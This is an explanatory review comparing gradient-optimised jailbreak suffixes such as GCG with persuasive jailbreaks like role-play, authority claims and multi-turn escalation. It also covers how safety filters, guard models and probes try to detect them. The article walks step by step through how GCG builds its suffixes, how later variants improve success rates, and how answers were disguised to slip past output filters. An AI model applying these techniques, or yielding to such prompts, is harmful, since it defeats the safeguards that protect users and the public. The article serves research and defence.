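# Gradient attacks and persuasive jailbreaks: how they differ, and whether safety filters can detect gradient-optimised inputs

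## Two kinds of jailbreak and the filters meant to stop them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its safety training or safeguards ought to prevent. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a role-play, a claim of authority, or a reason why the usual rules should not apply. Others contain a string that a program found by calculation and that means nothing to a human reader. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, place attacks on a range from gibberish suffixes to the social engineering that works on people, and treat fluency (how far a text reads like natural language) as a key difference between them. A program can measure fluency, but defenders still have to determine whether measuring it catches enough attacks without inconveniencing honest users too much.

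### From next-word prediction to refusal

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a four-token vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Once "all" has been added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. An early token can therefore affect every token after it, which is why attackers care so much about the first few words of a reply.

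The loss measures how wrong a prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example, the loss is about 0.82 if the next word was "all" and about 2.53 if it was "that", which the model gave a low probability. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each quantity that could change, giving the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that quantity changed slightly. Training computes the gradient for the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, and adjusts those weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

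A gradient attack keeps the weights fixed and applies this calculation to the input. The attacker picks a reply that the model ought to refuse to give (usually just its opening words) and works out how the loss on that reply would change if the input tokens were different. Input tokens that lower the loss make the forbidden reply more probable. Tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't adjust them by small amounts the way training adjusts weights. Algorithms such as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient, from 2023) are designed to work around this limitation.

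Language models learn to refuse late in training. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages: pretraining on a large body of text, instruction tuning on requests paired with proper responses, and preference alignment, in which the model learns from pairs of replies, one marked "accepted" and the other "rejected". In their example, a question about embezzling money, the accepted reply calls embezzlement a felony and declines to help, while the rejected reply starts to explain how to do it. After training on enough such pairs, the model is very likely to refuse a harmful request. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical refusal: "I'm sorry, but as a large language model I can't do that".

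This tendency is strong but not absolute. The function that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so the forbidden continuation remains possible but unlikely. The attacker has to find an input that makes it likely again.

### One request, two attacks

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for a pancake recipe. Two attackers want the recipe.

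| | Optimised string | Cover story |
|---|---|---|
| What the input contains | The request, then some twenty tokens of word fragments, stray punctuation and scraps of code that form no sentence | The same request, inside a message from a supposed kitchen inspector who must check the recipe for allergens before a school breakfast |
| Where the wording came from | A program that tried substitutions and kept those that made a reply beginning "Sure" more probable | A person, or another language model, with an idea of what might pass for a good reason |
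| What it acts on | The probabilities that the model computes | The model's reading of the situation: who is asking, and why |

Jain and colleagues tested suffixes of twenty tokens. The affirmative opening is also standard. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists a reply that begins with a word like "Sure" as an example of what such programs optimise for. The cover story works differently, according to NIST. Training has made the model good at following instructions and playing a part, and the attacker sets up a case in which those abilities conflict with the safety goal.

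Both kinds of jailbreak act on the model's probabilities, as every input does. A cover story works through its meaning, so a fair paraphrase should work about as well, whereas an optimised string depends on its exact tokens. Jain and colleagues built one of their defences on that assumption by having a second model paraphrase the prompt, in the hope that this would preserve the request but disrupt the string.

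The two kinds can also overlap, because an algorithm can produce fluent text. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak filters (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), describes two such attacks. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, while PAIR uses one language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly based on the target's answers. NIST adds that an attacker can make low perplexity a condition of the search. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. "Optimisation-based attack" is the wider term for any procedure that uses a score to improve an input, and gradient attacks are the subset that uses gradients.

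This overlap is the main source of difficulty for defenders. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a taxonomy of attack texts, separates how an attack was found from how its text is built, and classifies only the text. An input filter likewise receives a prompt without any record of how it was found, so it can detect optimisation only where optimisation has left traces in the wording.

Some jailbreaks use neither gibberish nor persuasion. NIST lists requests written in base64 (a way of writing data as plain characters) or in uncommon languages. These succeed when the model understands the text but its safety training never covered anything like it.

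An attacker's options also depend on their access to the model. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, uses the usual three grades. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, architecture and gradients. One with black-box access has only its inputs and outputs, and one with grey-box access also has a few extra signals, such as the probabilities of output tokens. A cover story needs only a chat window. A gradient attack needs white-box access to some model, though not necessarily the one under attack, because strings computed on a model with public weights sometimes work on others. This is called transfer, and it matters most in practice because, as Jain and colleagues point out, someone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing and doesn't need a jailbreak.

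### Jailbreak and prompt injection

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. In the plainest cases, a jailbreak comes from a user who wants the model to break its own rules, and a prompt injection comes from a third party. The third party plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and a model working for somebody else reads them and carries them out. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) makes roughly this distinction, but calls the planted kind "indirect" injection, since a user can also inject instructions by typing text that overrides those of the application's developer.

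Damianakis and Psounis offer cleaner definitions. They define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to obtain content that the model's safety training should withhold. They define an injection by how it works, which is that untrusted text overrides trusted instructions because the model fails to keep the two apart. On these definitions, neither class contains the other. Text that makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks no safety rule. A cover story used to get withheld content from a model that has no developer's instructions is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no trusted instructions to override.

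A filter that checks only the user's message will miss an injection in a fetched web page. A filter that looks for harmful content may pass an injection even when it checks the right text, because an instruction to recommend another shop, for example, isn't harmful in itself. Meaningless optimised strings appear in both kinds of attack, so a detector built for one may help against the other if the operator runs it on the text that contains the attack.

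### Where a filter sits and what it checks

A filter placed before the model checks the prompt. This saves computation, since the model never processes a rejected prompt, but the filter has to decide before there is an answer to check. A filter placed after the model checks the answer instead, which is useful because dangerous instructions are dangerous whatever string or story produced them. However, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past the output filter on an Anthropic system by having the model disguise its answers. Such an answer could look harmless unless it was read together with the prompt.

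Their remedy was a filter that reads the prompt and the answer together as the model writes. People hired to attack the system found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per query as they had with separate input and output filters. The new filter took about 50% more computation to run. The two systems guarded different models, but Cunningham and colleagues give reasons to think that this mattered little. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) makes the same case on a smaller scale, noting that a classifier that passes a prompt as safe may flag it when it can also read the reply.

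A filter can also use the model's activations, the long lists of intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. In the simplest design that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) considers, the probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token and averages the sums into one score. This adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. However, a probe requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, which the model's owner has but a company that rents the model over the internet usually lacks.

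Wherever it sits, a filter can check whether a text looks strange, typically by measuring its perplexity. It can also check whether the text seeks or contains harm, typically with a guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists both among the signals for screening inputs. The two checks fail on different inputs. A check for strangeness suits the meaningless string but misses the kitchen inspector's message, which is in ordinary English. It will also block harmless text that is odd. Wang and colleagues accordingly describe perplexity filters as limited to attacks with unreadable suffixes.

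A filter that checks for harm may struggle less with optimised strings than with persuasive jailbreaks. GCG leaves the request in plain words and adds its string at the end, so a guard model that ignored the string could easily detect the request. PAIR rewrites the request itself, and a cover story may do the same. But guard models are also neural networks, so an attacker could optimise a string against the guard and the model together. Boreiko and colleagues warn that defences of this sort remain vulnerable to such adaptive attacks, which are designed with a particular defence in mind.

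### Counting successes and errors

A filter might score each prompt from 0 to 10 and flag anything above 5. If four attacks score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five harmless prompts score 7, 4, 2, 2 and 1, the filter flags three of the attacks and one of the harmless prompts. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags, which here is 20%.

The attack that scored 3 reaches the model. If the model gives a harmful answer, the attack success rate is one in four, or 25%. If the model refuses, the rate is zero, even though the filter missed an attack. A jailbreak succeeds only if it passes the filter and the model then gives a harmful answer, so Wang and colleagues separately report the share of attacks that pass the filter.

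An attack success rate also depends on what is counted. If an attacker tries ten times on each of ten requests and succeeds once on six of them, the rate is 6% of attempts but 60% of requests. A person, or more often another model, must also judge which answers were harmful. Hong and colleagues found that the rate could shift when they judged identical answers again with different information about the request. They also found that a low rate can reflect the model's failure to carry out a disguised request rather than its safety. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses the model's response to the undisguised request as a baseline and measures how much worse the attack makes its behaviour. No judge is perfect, and Boreiko and colleagues remark that a perfect one would solve the whole jailbreak problem.

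The false positive rate depends on the threshold. In the example, raising the threshold from 5 to 7.5 stops the filter from flagging any harmless prompts, but it then misses two attacks instead of one. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt in which the attack has the higher score. In the example, this is true of 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. A detector that guesses would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

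AUROC gives weight to thresholds that flag too many harmless prompts for any operator to accept. The detector that scored 0.85 rejected a fifth of harmless prompts at a threshold of 5. Real services need far lower false-positive rates. Jain and colleagues judged their perplexity filter too strict to use alone because it flagged about one harmless prompt in ten. The system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on live traffic flagged 0.05% of it, counting both correct and mistaken flags. Out of a million harmless prompts, a rate of one in ten would flag 100,000, and a rate of 0.05% would flag 500.

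## How a gradient attack builds its string

Many gradient attacks on language models derive from GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG searches for an adversarial suffix, a string of optimised tokens added after the user's request. The search starts from arbitrary filler, such as a row of exclamation marks, and changes one token at a time.

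### Scoring a suffix by the opening of the reply

To compare two suffixes, the attacker needs a score. GCG uses the loss on a target opening, such as "Sure, here is a recipe for pancakes" for the model that refuses pancake recipes. If x is the whole input, suffix included, and t₁ to t_H are the tokens of the target, the loss is

L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x) = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_{H−1})]

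The probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Suppose a target has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.8. The product is 0.0072 and the loss is 4.93, nearly all of which comes from the first token. A suffix that raised the first probability to 0.6 and left the others unchanged would cut the loss to 0.84.

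Zou and colleagues considered using a complete harmful answer as the target. But a request has many possible answers, and the model might never have been likely to write the one chosen. A complete answer also fits only one request, whereas they wanted suffixes that would work on many. Targeting only the first word would be too loose, because a suffix with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke would make "Sure" very likely without producing a harmful answer. They therefore chose a target in which the model agrees to help and repeats the request.

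The method relies on the model continuing as it began. It often does, but a low loss doesn't guarantee it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAO-Attack* that a model given a GCG prompt may open its reply exactly as the attacker wanted and then refuse.

### One step of the search

A twenty-token suffix with a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. Running the model on each would show which swap lowers the loss most but take far too long, so GCG uses the gradient to choose which swaps to test.

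GCG gets round the discreteness of tokens by using the model's embedding lookup. The model looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations. This lookup can be written as a sum. Each slot in the suffix gets one switch for every token in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the token now in the slot and 0 for all the others. The slot's embedding is the sum of all the token embeddings, each multiplied by its switch. A switch set to 0.3 doesn't correspond to any actual text, but the arithmetic still works, so the loss has a slope with respect to every switch. A single backward pass through the model computes all these slopes.

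The slopes rank the possible swaps. If a slot holds a token with embedding e_i, and the candidate to replace it has embedding e_v, the estimated change in the loss is

∇L · (e_v − e_i)

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the slot's embedding. The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. This is a first-order estimate. It assumes that the loss keeps rising or falling in a straight line all the way from one token to the other.

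With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, one step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for all twenty slots of the current suffix.
2. For each slot, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates. This leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Make 512 candidates. Each is a copy of the current suffix in which one slot, picked at random, gets a random token from that slot's shortlist.
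4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its true loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start the next step from it.

The published procedure compares the candidates only with one another, so the best candidate replaces the current suffix even if the replacement has a higher loss. For their transfer experiments, Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps and kept the suffix with the lowest loss.

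Most of this was already in AutoPrompt, a method from 2020. AutoPrompt picks one slot at each step and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over all the slots. This seemingly minor change greatly raised the success rate when Zou and colleagues tried to make models output specific harmful strings word for word. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded with 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt with 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%.

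They also tried two methods that let the suffix vary continuously during the search, but neither produced an exact match on either model. Embeddings that break a model are easy to find, according to Zou and colleagues, but they usually correspond to no real tokens, and a chat window accepts only text.

### Why the algorithm tests its candidates

HotFlip, an older method, always made the swap that the gradient ranked first. A small example shows how this can go wrong.

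Take a suffix with two slots and a vocabulary of five words. The target is the single word "Sure", in reply to the request for a pancake recipe. Each word's embedding is just one number: cloud is −1, lamp is 0, spoon is 1, river is 2 and violin is 4. Let a be the number in slot 1 and b the number in slot 2, and suppose that the loss is

L = 1.9 + 0.25(a − 2)² + 0.1(b − 4)²

The suffix starts as "lamp lamp", so a and b are both 0 and the loss is 4.5. The probability of "Sure" is e^(−4.5), or about 1.1%. The slope of the loss is −1.0 in slot 1 and −0.8 in slot 2. The estimated effect of a swap is the slope times the change in the number. A shortlist of two words per slot gives four swaps to test.

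| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Estimated loss | True loss | True probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| violin in slot 1 | −4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| violin in slot 2 | −3.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 5.5% |
| river in slot 1 | −2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.0% |
| river in slot 2 | −1.6 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.7% |

The swap that the gradient ranks highest, violin in slot 1, doesn't lower the loss. The loss in that slot is lowest when the word's number is 2, and violin, at 4, gives the same loss as lamp. Four runs of the model are enough to find the best swap, which is violin in slot 2. In the next step, the same procedure puts river in slot 1. The loss falls to 1.9 and the probability of "Sure" rises to 15%, after which no single swap gives a better result.

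In a real model, an embedding has thousands of numbers, so a swap can also move the embedding in the wrong direction. Xu and colleagues show that GCG's ranking mixes direction with distance, so a distant token somewhat off the best direction can outrank a nearer one exactly along it. Unlike in the example, the slots also affect each other, so the attacker has to recompute the gradient after every swap.

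### What the search costs

Testing the candidates takes up most of the computation. A run of 500 steps with 512 candidates each requires 256,000 evaluations of the model, and optimising against two models at once doubles that to 512,000. Jain and colleagues put the original attack at 513,000 evaluations over two models. One gradient computation per step on each model would account for the extra thousand. Without the shortlists, a single step would have to try all 640,000 swaps, which is more evaluations than this entire run uses.

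A suffix meant to work on many requests takes more computation still, because each candidate has to be scored on every request. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on 25 harmful requests, summing the losses and adding a new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. The resulting suffix also worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B and 84% of those to Llama-2-7B-Chat. An attacker can therefore run the search once and reuse the suffix, sometimes on other models.

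Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers, because an attacker can adjust pixels smoothly but not tokens. The computation is still modest in absolute terms. Xu and colleagues timed I-GCG, a successor to GCG, at 5.7 seconds per step on a single data-centre GPU, with half as many candidates per step as the original. At that speed, 500 steps take about 48 minutes.

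### Why the result is usually gibberish

The loss contains no term for the probability of the suffix, so a grammatical suffix and a string of word fragments score the same if they make the opening equally likely. Very few of the possible twenty-token sequences are readable English, and the search doesn't favour them. Changing one token at a time makes readable results even less likely, because a single random replacement usually spoils a sentence.

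As Jain and colleagues observe, people don't normally check a model's inputs, so attackers had little reason to make the string look natural. The string also doesn't have to preserve the meaning of an original text. That was a requirement in older work on fooling text classifiers, because a classifier would have been right to change its answer if the meaning had changed. A perplexity filter, however, gives attackers a reason to want fluent text.

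Jain and colleagues tested an attacker who responds by adding a perplexity term to the loss. GCG couldn't optimise for both low perplexity and a successful attack. As they gave the perplexity term more weight, the attack's success rate soon fell below that of the same harmful requests with no suffix. This was a limitation of the search methods available in 2023, and later methods can produce fluent text.

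Even without such a term, the output isn't always pure noise. Zou and colleagues found a suffix containing a readable phrase that amounted to an instruction to begin the reply in the way the loss rewarded. They had the impression that suffixes optimised on several requests and several models more often had some recognisable structure. That makes sense if plain instructions can raise the probability of the target. A defender therefore can't count on every GCG suffix being equally strange throughout.

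### What a suffix does inside the model

The loss explains why the search settles on a particular suffix, but not why that suffix works on a model that has learned to refuse. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, looked for the reason in attention, the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran GCG 1,200 times on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, optimising each suffix for one harmful request, and then tried the suffixes on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

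Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the model's reply to mark where the reply begins. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked these tokens from taking information from the suffix, leaving all other connections intact. Nearly every jailbreak then failed. Blocking the suffix's connections to other parts of the text, such as the opening of the reply, made the attack fail only occasionally.

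The suffix evidently goes on helping after the model has begun to agree. To test whether the cut worked only by preventing the model from writing "Sure", the researchers wrote the affirmative opening into the reply themselves and made the cut again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, using 300 pairs of prompts with the same request, one a successful jailbreak and one a failure. In each pair, they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the success into the failure. Most of the failed prompts then worked, although their text hadn't changed. The two interventions together are good evidence that the route from suffix to template tokens causes the jailbreak.

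To measure how strongly a suffix uses this route, Ben-Tov and colleagues computed a dominance score. The attention output at the last template token is a sum of contributions from all the tokens up to that point. The score is the suffix's share of that sum, counting only the part of its contribution that points in the same direction as the total. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as any other kind of suffix tested, including random text, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak that demanded cooperation. In successful attacks, the harmful request's own contribution also shrank sharply. The researchers call this hijacking because the suffix crowds out the request at the point where the reply begins.

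Suffixes that hijacked more strongly tended to work on more requests, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest. The pattern held even among prompts that the model refused, so it wasn't just a by-product of success. When the researchers changed GCG's objective to favour hijacking, suffixes optimised on one request had a higher average success rate over all requests. It rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 and from 35% to 39% on Qwen2.5.

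Weakening the route had the opposite effect. Ben-Tov and colleagues cut the strongest 1% of the attention links between the user's text and the template tokens to a tenth of their strength. On prompts chosen so that about 60% succeeded without the change, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about two percentage points. This is promising, but GCG found the suffixes on unprotected models, and an attacker who optimised against the weakened links might do better. Most of the analysis also concerns one small model and one attack.

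Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffix contributes without settling what that contribution is. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, propose that the suffix can contribute a meaningful feature, such as a style or format of answer that the model has learned. On this view, a suffix that looks like noise to a person affects the model somewhat like an instruction to answer in numbered points.

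Zhao and colleagues collected harmless questions, rewrote all the answers either as poems or as numbered points, and computed a suffix to produce each format. On Llama-2-7B, the suffix for numbered points produced that format for 87% of new harmless questions. It also got harmful answers to 68% of harmful requests, although it was computed from harmless data. The poem suffix produced its format just as reliably but got no harmful answers. On Mistral-7B, which has weaker safety training, the poem suffix got harmful answers to 67% of harmful requests. A strong format can therefore displace refusal, but whether it does depends on the format and the model.

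Zhao and colleagues then computed suffixes from harmful questions and answers and tried them on harmless questions to see what other effects they had. One made Llama-2 answer in bullet points 79% of the time. Another led to answers that resembled BASIC programs, and a third to repetitive answers. The last two were embeddings rather than tokens, so they could not be typed into a chat window. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their suffixes had no recognisable effect on style.

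All of these suffixes came from their own method, which optimises embeddings and, when text is needed, moves them to the nearest real tokens. Their evidence on GCG is less direct. They compared the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes the next token's probabilities, for 100 harmful requests with and without a GCG suffix. The state for the request and suffix together correlated at 0.73 with the state for the suffix alone and at 0.57 with the state for the request alone. With a row of exclamation marks as the suffix, the correlations were 0.01 with the suffix alone and 0.99 with the request alone. GCG suffixes clearly influence the final state strongly, but these correlations can't show that the influence amounts to a recognisable feature.

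In a further experiment without a suffix, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 harmless questions with answers in numbered points. The model then gave harmful answers to 73% of harmful requests, compared with 0.5% after fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary harmless data. This supports the idea that a dominant format can weaken refusal, though changing a model's weights is a much bigger intervention than adding twenty tokens to a prompt.

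In both accounts, a successful suffix outweighs the request just before the reply begins. They could both be right, since the suffix might contribute a format and do so through attention to the template tokens. However, if a suffix worked simply by standing in for a formatting instruction, an ordinary formatting instruction should affect the model similarly. In the experiments of Ben-Tov and colleagues, such instructions had far lower dominance scores than GCG suffixes. Either GCG finds a much stronger version of the feature than plain words can express, or many of its suffixes work by dominance alone and carry no feature that a person would recognise. The experiments can't settle this, partly because the two groups studied different models and mostly different suffixes.

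### What later variants improved

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested GCG on newer models. They used AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had compiled, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. GCG succeeded 62.6% of the time on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% on a Llama 3.2 model with one billion, and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model with about twenty billion. The rates were higher on requests for harmful code, at 66.1%, 63.4% and 12.3% respectively.

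Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack in this way. That may be true, but the three models come from different developers and differ in much more than size. The search was also much smaller than the original, using 20,000 evaluations (200 steps of 100 candidates) instead of 256,000. A 4% rate in the smaller search doesn't show how GPT-OSS-20B would fare against a full run.

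The re-examination also casts doubt on many published success rates. A common shortcut is to count any answer without a phrase like "I'm sorry" as a success. By that test, GCG succeeded 93.3% of the time on the Qwen model and 68.7% on the Llama model, both around thirty percentage points higher than when GPT-4o judged the answers. Tan and colleagues also added randomness to the search, so that it would sometimes accept a worse suffix to avoid getting stuck. This brought no clear gain on the Llama model, where GPT-4o judged 37.8% of attacks successful, compared with 39.9% for plain GCG.

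TAO-Attack, the method of Xu and colleagues, did considerably better than its predecessors. They counted a success only if the answer passed a check for refusals, a check by GPT-4 and a check by a person. With the same fixed starting suffix for both methods and a limit of 1,000 steps, the results were:

| Model | I-GCG: success | I-GCG: average steps | TAO-Attack: success | TAO-Attack: average steps |
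|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 68% | 604 | 92% | 305 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 80% | 406 | 100% | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100% | 66 | 100% | 21 |

With 256 candidates per step, 305 steps require about 78,000 evaluations, under a third of the original budget for one model. Each step takes slightly longer than with I-GCG, but the saving is still large.

Most of the improvement came from changing GCG's objective. In a separate test, a better ranking of swaps raised the success rate only from 55% to 65%. Changing the objective to also count refusals after the affirmative opening then raised it to 100% and cut the average number of steps from 620 to 261. The models tested had about seven billion parameters and were already at least a year old, so these results don't show how well the method would work against the strongest current systems.

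Neither the randomised search nor TAO-Attack has a term in its objective that rewards readable suffixes, so both produce the same kind of string as GCG. For a filter that looks for strange text, this matters more than the gain in efficiency.

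## How a persuasive jailbreak works

A persuasive jailbreak gives the model a reason to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, or a setting in which answering seems normal. People wrote the first ones by hand and shared them online, and attackers have since automated the work.

### The main families

In a role-play or fiction jailbreak, the attacker asks the model to answer as a character, or to write a scene in which somebody explains the forbidden information. An attacker who wants the pancake recipe might ask for a story in which a cook dictates it to an apprentice.

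A claim of authority or purpose changes who seems to be asking, or why, but not the request itself. The kitchen inspector's message is an example. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy for jailbreak detection, also includes prompts that cite real or invented experts. Sometimes the user only says that the request is for research.

Escalation spreads the request over several turns. The attacker might ask about the history of breakfast, then what goes into a batter, then the quantities. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes a method called Crescendo, in which each message builds on the model's last reply and moves one step closer to the goal. Social psychologists call a similar tactic foot-in-the-door, because a person who has agreed to something small is more likely to agree to something larger. *TACT-Bench* (2026) uses both methods against models that operate tools, where the attacker wants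 the model to take a prohibited action rather than write prohibited text. Its foot-in-the-door attack divides the request into six steps by default.

The widest family borrows from research on how people influence each other. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) listed 40 techniques in 13 groups from psychology, sociology, marketing and other fields, including logical appeals, expert endorsements, compliments, time pressure, false promises and threats. They treat role-play separately because it gives the model instructions to follow rather than reasons to agree. In practice, attackers combine families. For example, a user who claims to be a kitchen inspector and needs a recipe before breakfast starts in ten minutes is using both authority and time pressure.

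### Why safety training leaves gaps

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two failures of safety training, the first of which it calls competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and a prompt can make the first two conflict with the third. One attack in the paper asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model tends to follow this instruction because it looks harmless, and after that opening, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. GCG computes a string to elicit the same kind of opening, whereas this attack asks for it directly.

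To test whether the wording mattered, Wei and colleagues changed it. GPT-4 answered 7 of 32 harmful requests when told to start with the agreeable opening, but only 2 when told to start with "Hello!" instead. In another attack, they told the model not to apologise or use words common in refusals. This worked on 8 requests, and on none when they reversed the rules. The numbers are small, but the original wording worked better in both comparisons.

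Wei and colleagues attribute the success of requests in base64 to the second failure, mismatched generalisation, which arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. When they wrote requests in base64 and asked for answers in base64 too, GPT-4 answered about a third of them. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't show this weakness, because it mostly failed to understand the requests. The elaborate or unfamiliar story in a persuasive jailbreak could fall outside the range of safety training in the same way.

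Training against one family of attacks doesn't necessarily help with the others. A popular role-play prompt worked on 75% of the requests to GPT-4 and none of the requests to Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Claude refused even a harmless request made within that role-play. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack worked on Claude.

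Wei and colleagues argued that larger models wouldn't solve either problem. The objectives would still conflict, and new abilities would bring new kinds of input for safety training to cover. They also argued that a safety mechanism has to be about as capable as the model it protects. A filter that can't decode base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it, and a weak filter may miss a harmful request in a subtle story.

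Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect the commercial models or their training data, so their evidence for the two failures was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a hypothesis, and refines it according to the kinds of text a model trains on. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resisted one at a time, and reports supporting results. However, a successful combination is hard to attribute to one failure, and the strongest combinations that Wei and colleagues tried drew on both.

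*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) compared a model's activations when it receives only the last message of a Crescendo attack with its activations when it receives the whole conversation. By the end of the full conversation, the activations for the harmful answer were closer to those for harmless text than to those for harmful text. The researchers suggest this may happen because no single turn contains an openly harmful context, so the model keeps treating the exchange as harmless.

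If that is right, escalation may work because the model represents less danger, rather than because helpfulness outweighs the danger. An attack that only demands an agreeable opening might instead suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Other interpretability research has found that models encode refusal separately from harmfulness, so this is possible, but the two kinds of attack need testing side by side.

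### The 2024 persuasion experiments

Zeng and colleagues were the first to test such a wide range of persuasion techniques on language models. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite a harmful request using a specified technique from their list of 40. In the first experiment, they used it to rewrite each of 42 requests 20 times with every technique, producing 33,600 prompts. They tested these on another copy of GPT-3.5, which refused all the requests in their plain form. GPT-4 rated the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

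Logical appeals and endorsements by authorities were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% for some kinds of harm. Threats generally did worse. The ranking also varied with the kind of harm. Logical appeals worked well for unauthorised legal advice but less well for political campaigning, where negative emotional appeals did better.

For the second experiment, Zeng and colleagues retrained the rewriting model on 230 prompts that had succeeded in the first. They then tried the techniques one after another on each of 50 requests from AdvBench, stopping when one worked or after ten passes through the list, which allowed up to 400 attempts per request. Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4 each gave harmful answers to 92% of the requests, and GPT-3.5 to 94%. With three passes, the rate for Llama-2 was 68%, and the two Claude models of the time gave no harmful answers.

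All of these models are now several generations old, but the experiments are still evidence that reworded requests could defeat safety training without any gradient, and that susceptibility differed greatly between developers. Zeng and colleagues also suggested that stronger models might be easier to persuade because they understand persuasion better. GPT-4 was more susceptible than GPT-3.5 in the early passes, but after three passes the success rates were close, at 88% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-3.5. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, had found that role-play worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4.

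### How far the comparison with people goes

Newer models still respond to some of the tactics that work on people. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, held 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They tested seven principles of influence that one of them, the psychologist Robert Cialdini, had described in people. On average, the principles raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, according to Jordan's (2026) summary in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. The strongest principle was commitment, a form of foot-in-the-door. The models complied with over a third of the requests without any persuasion, so many of the requests can't have been ones they firmly refused.

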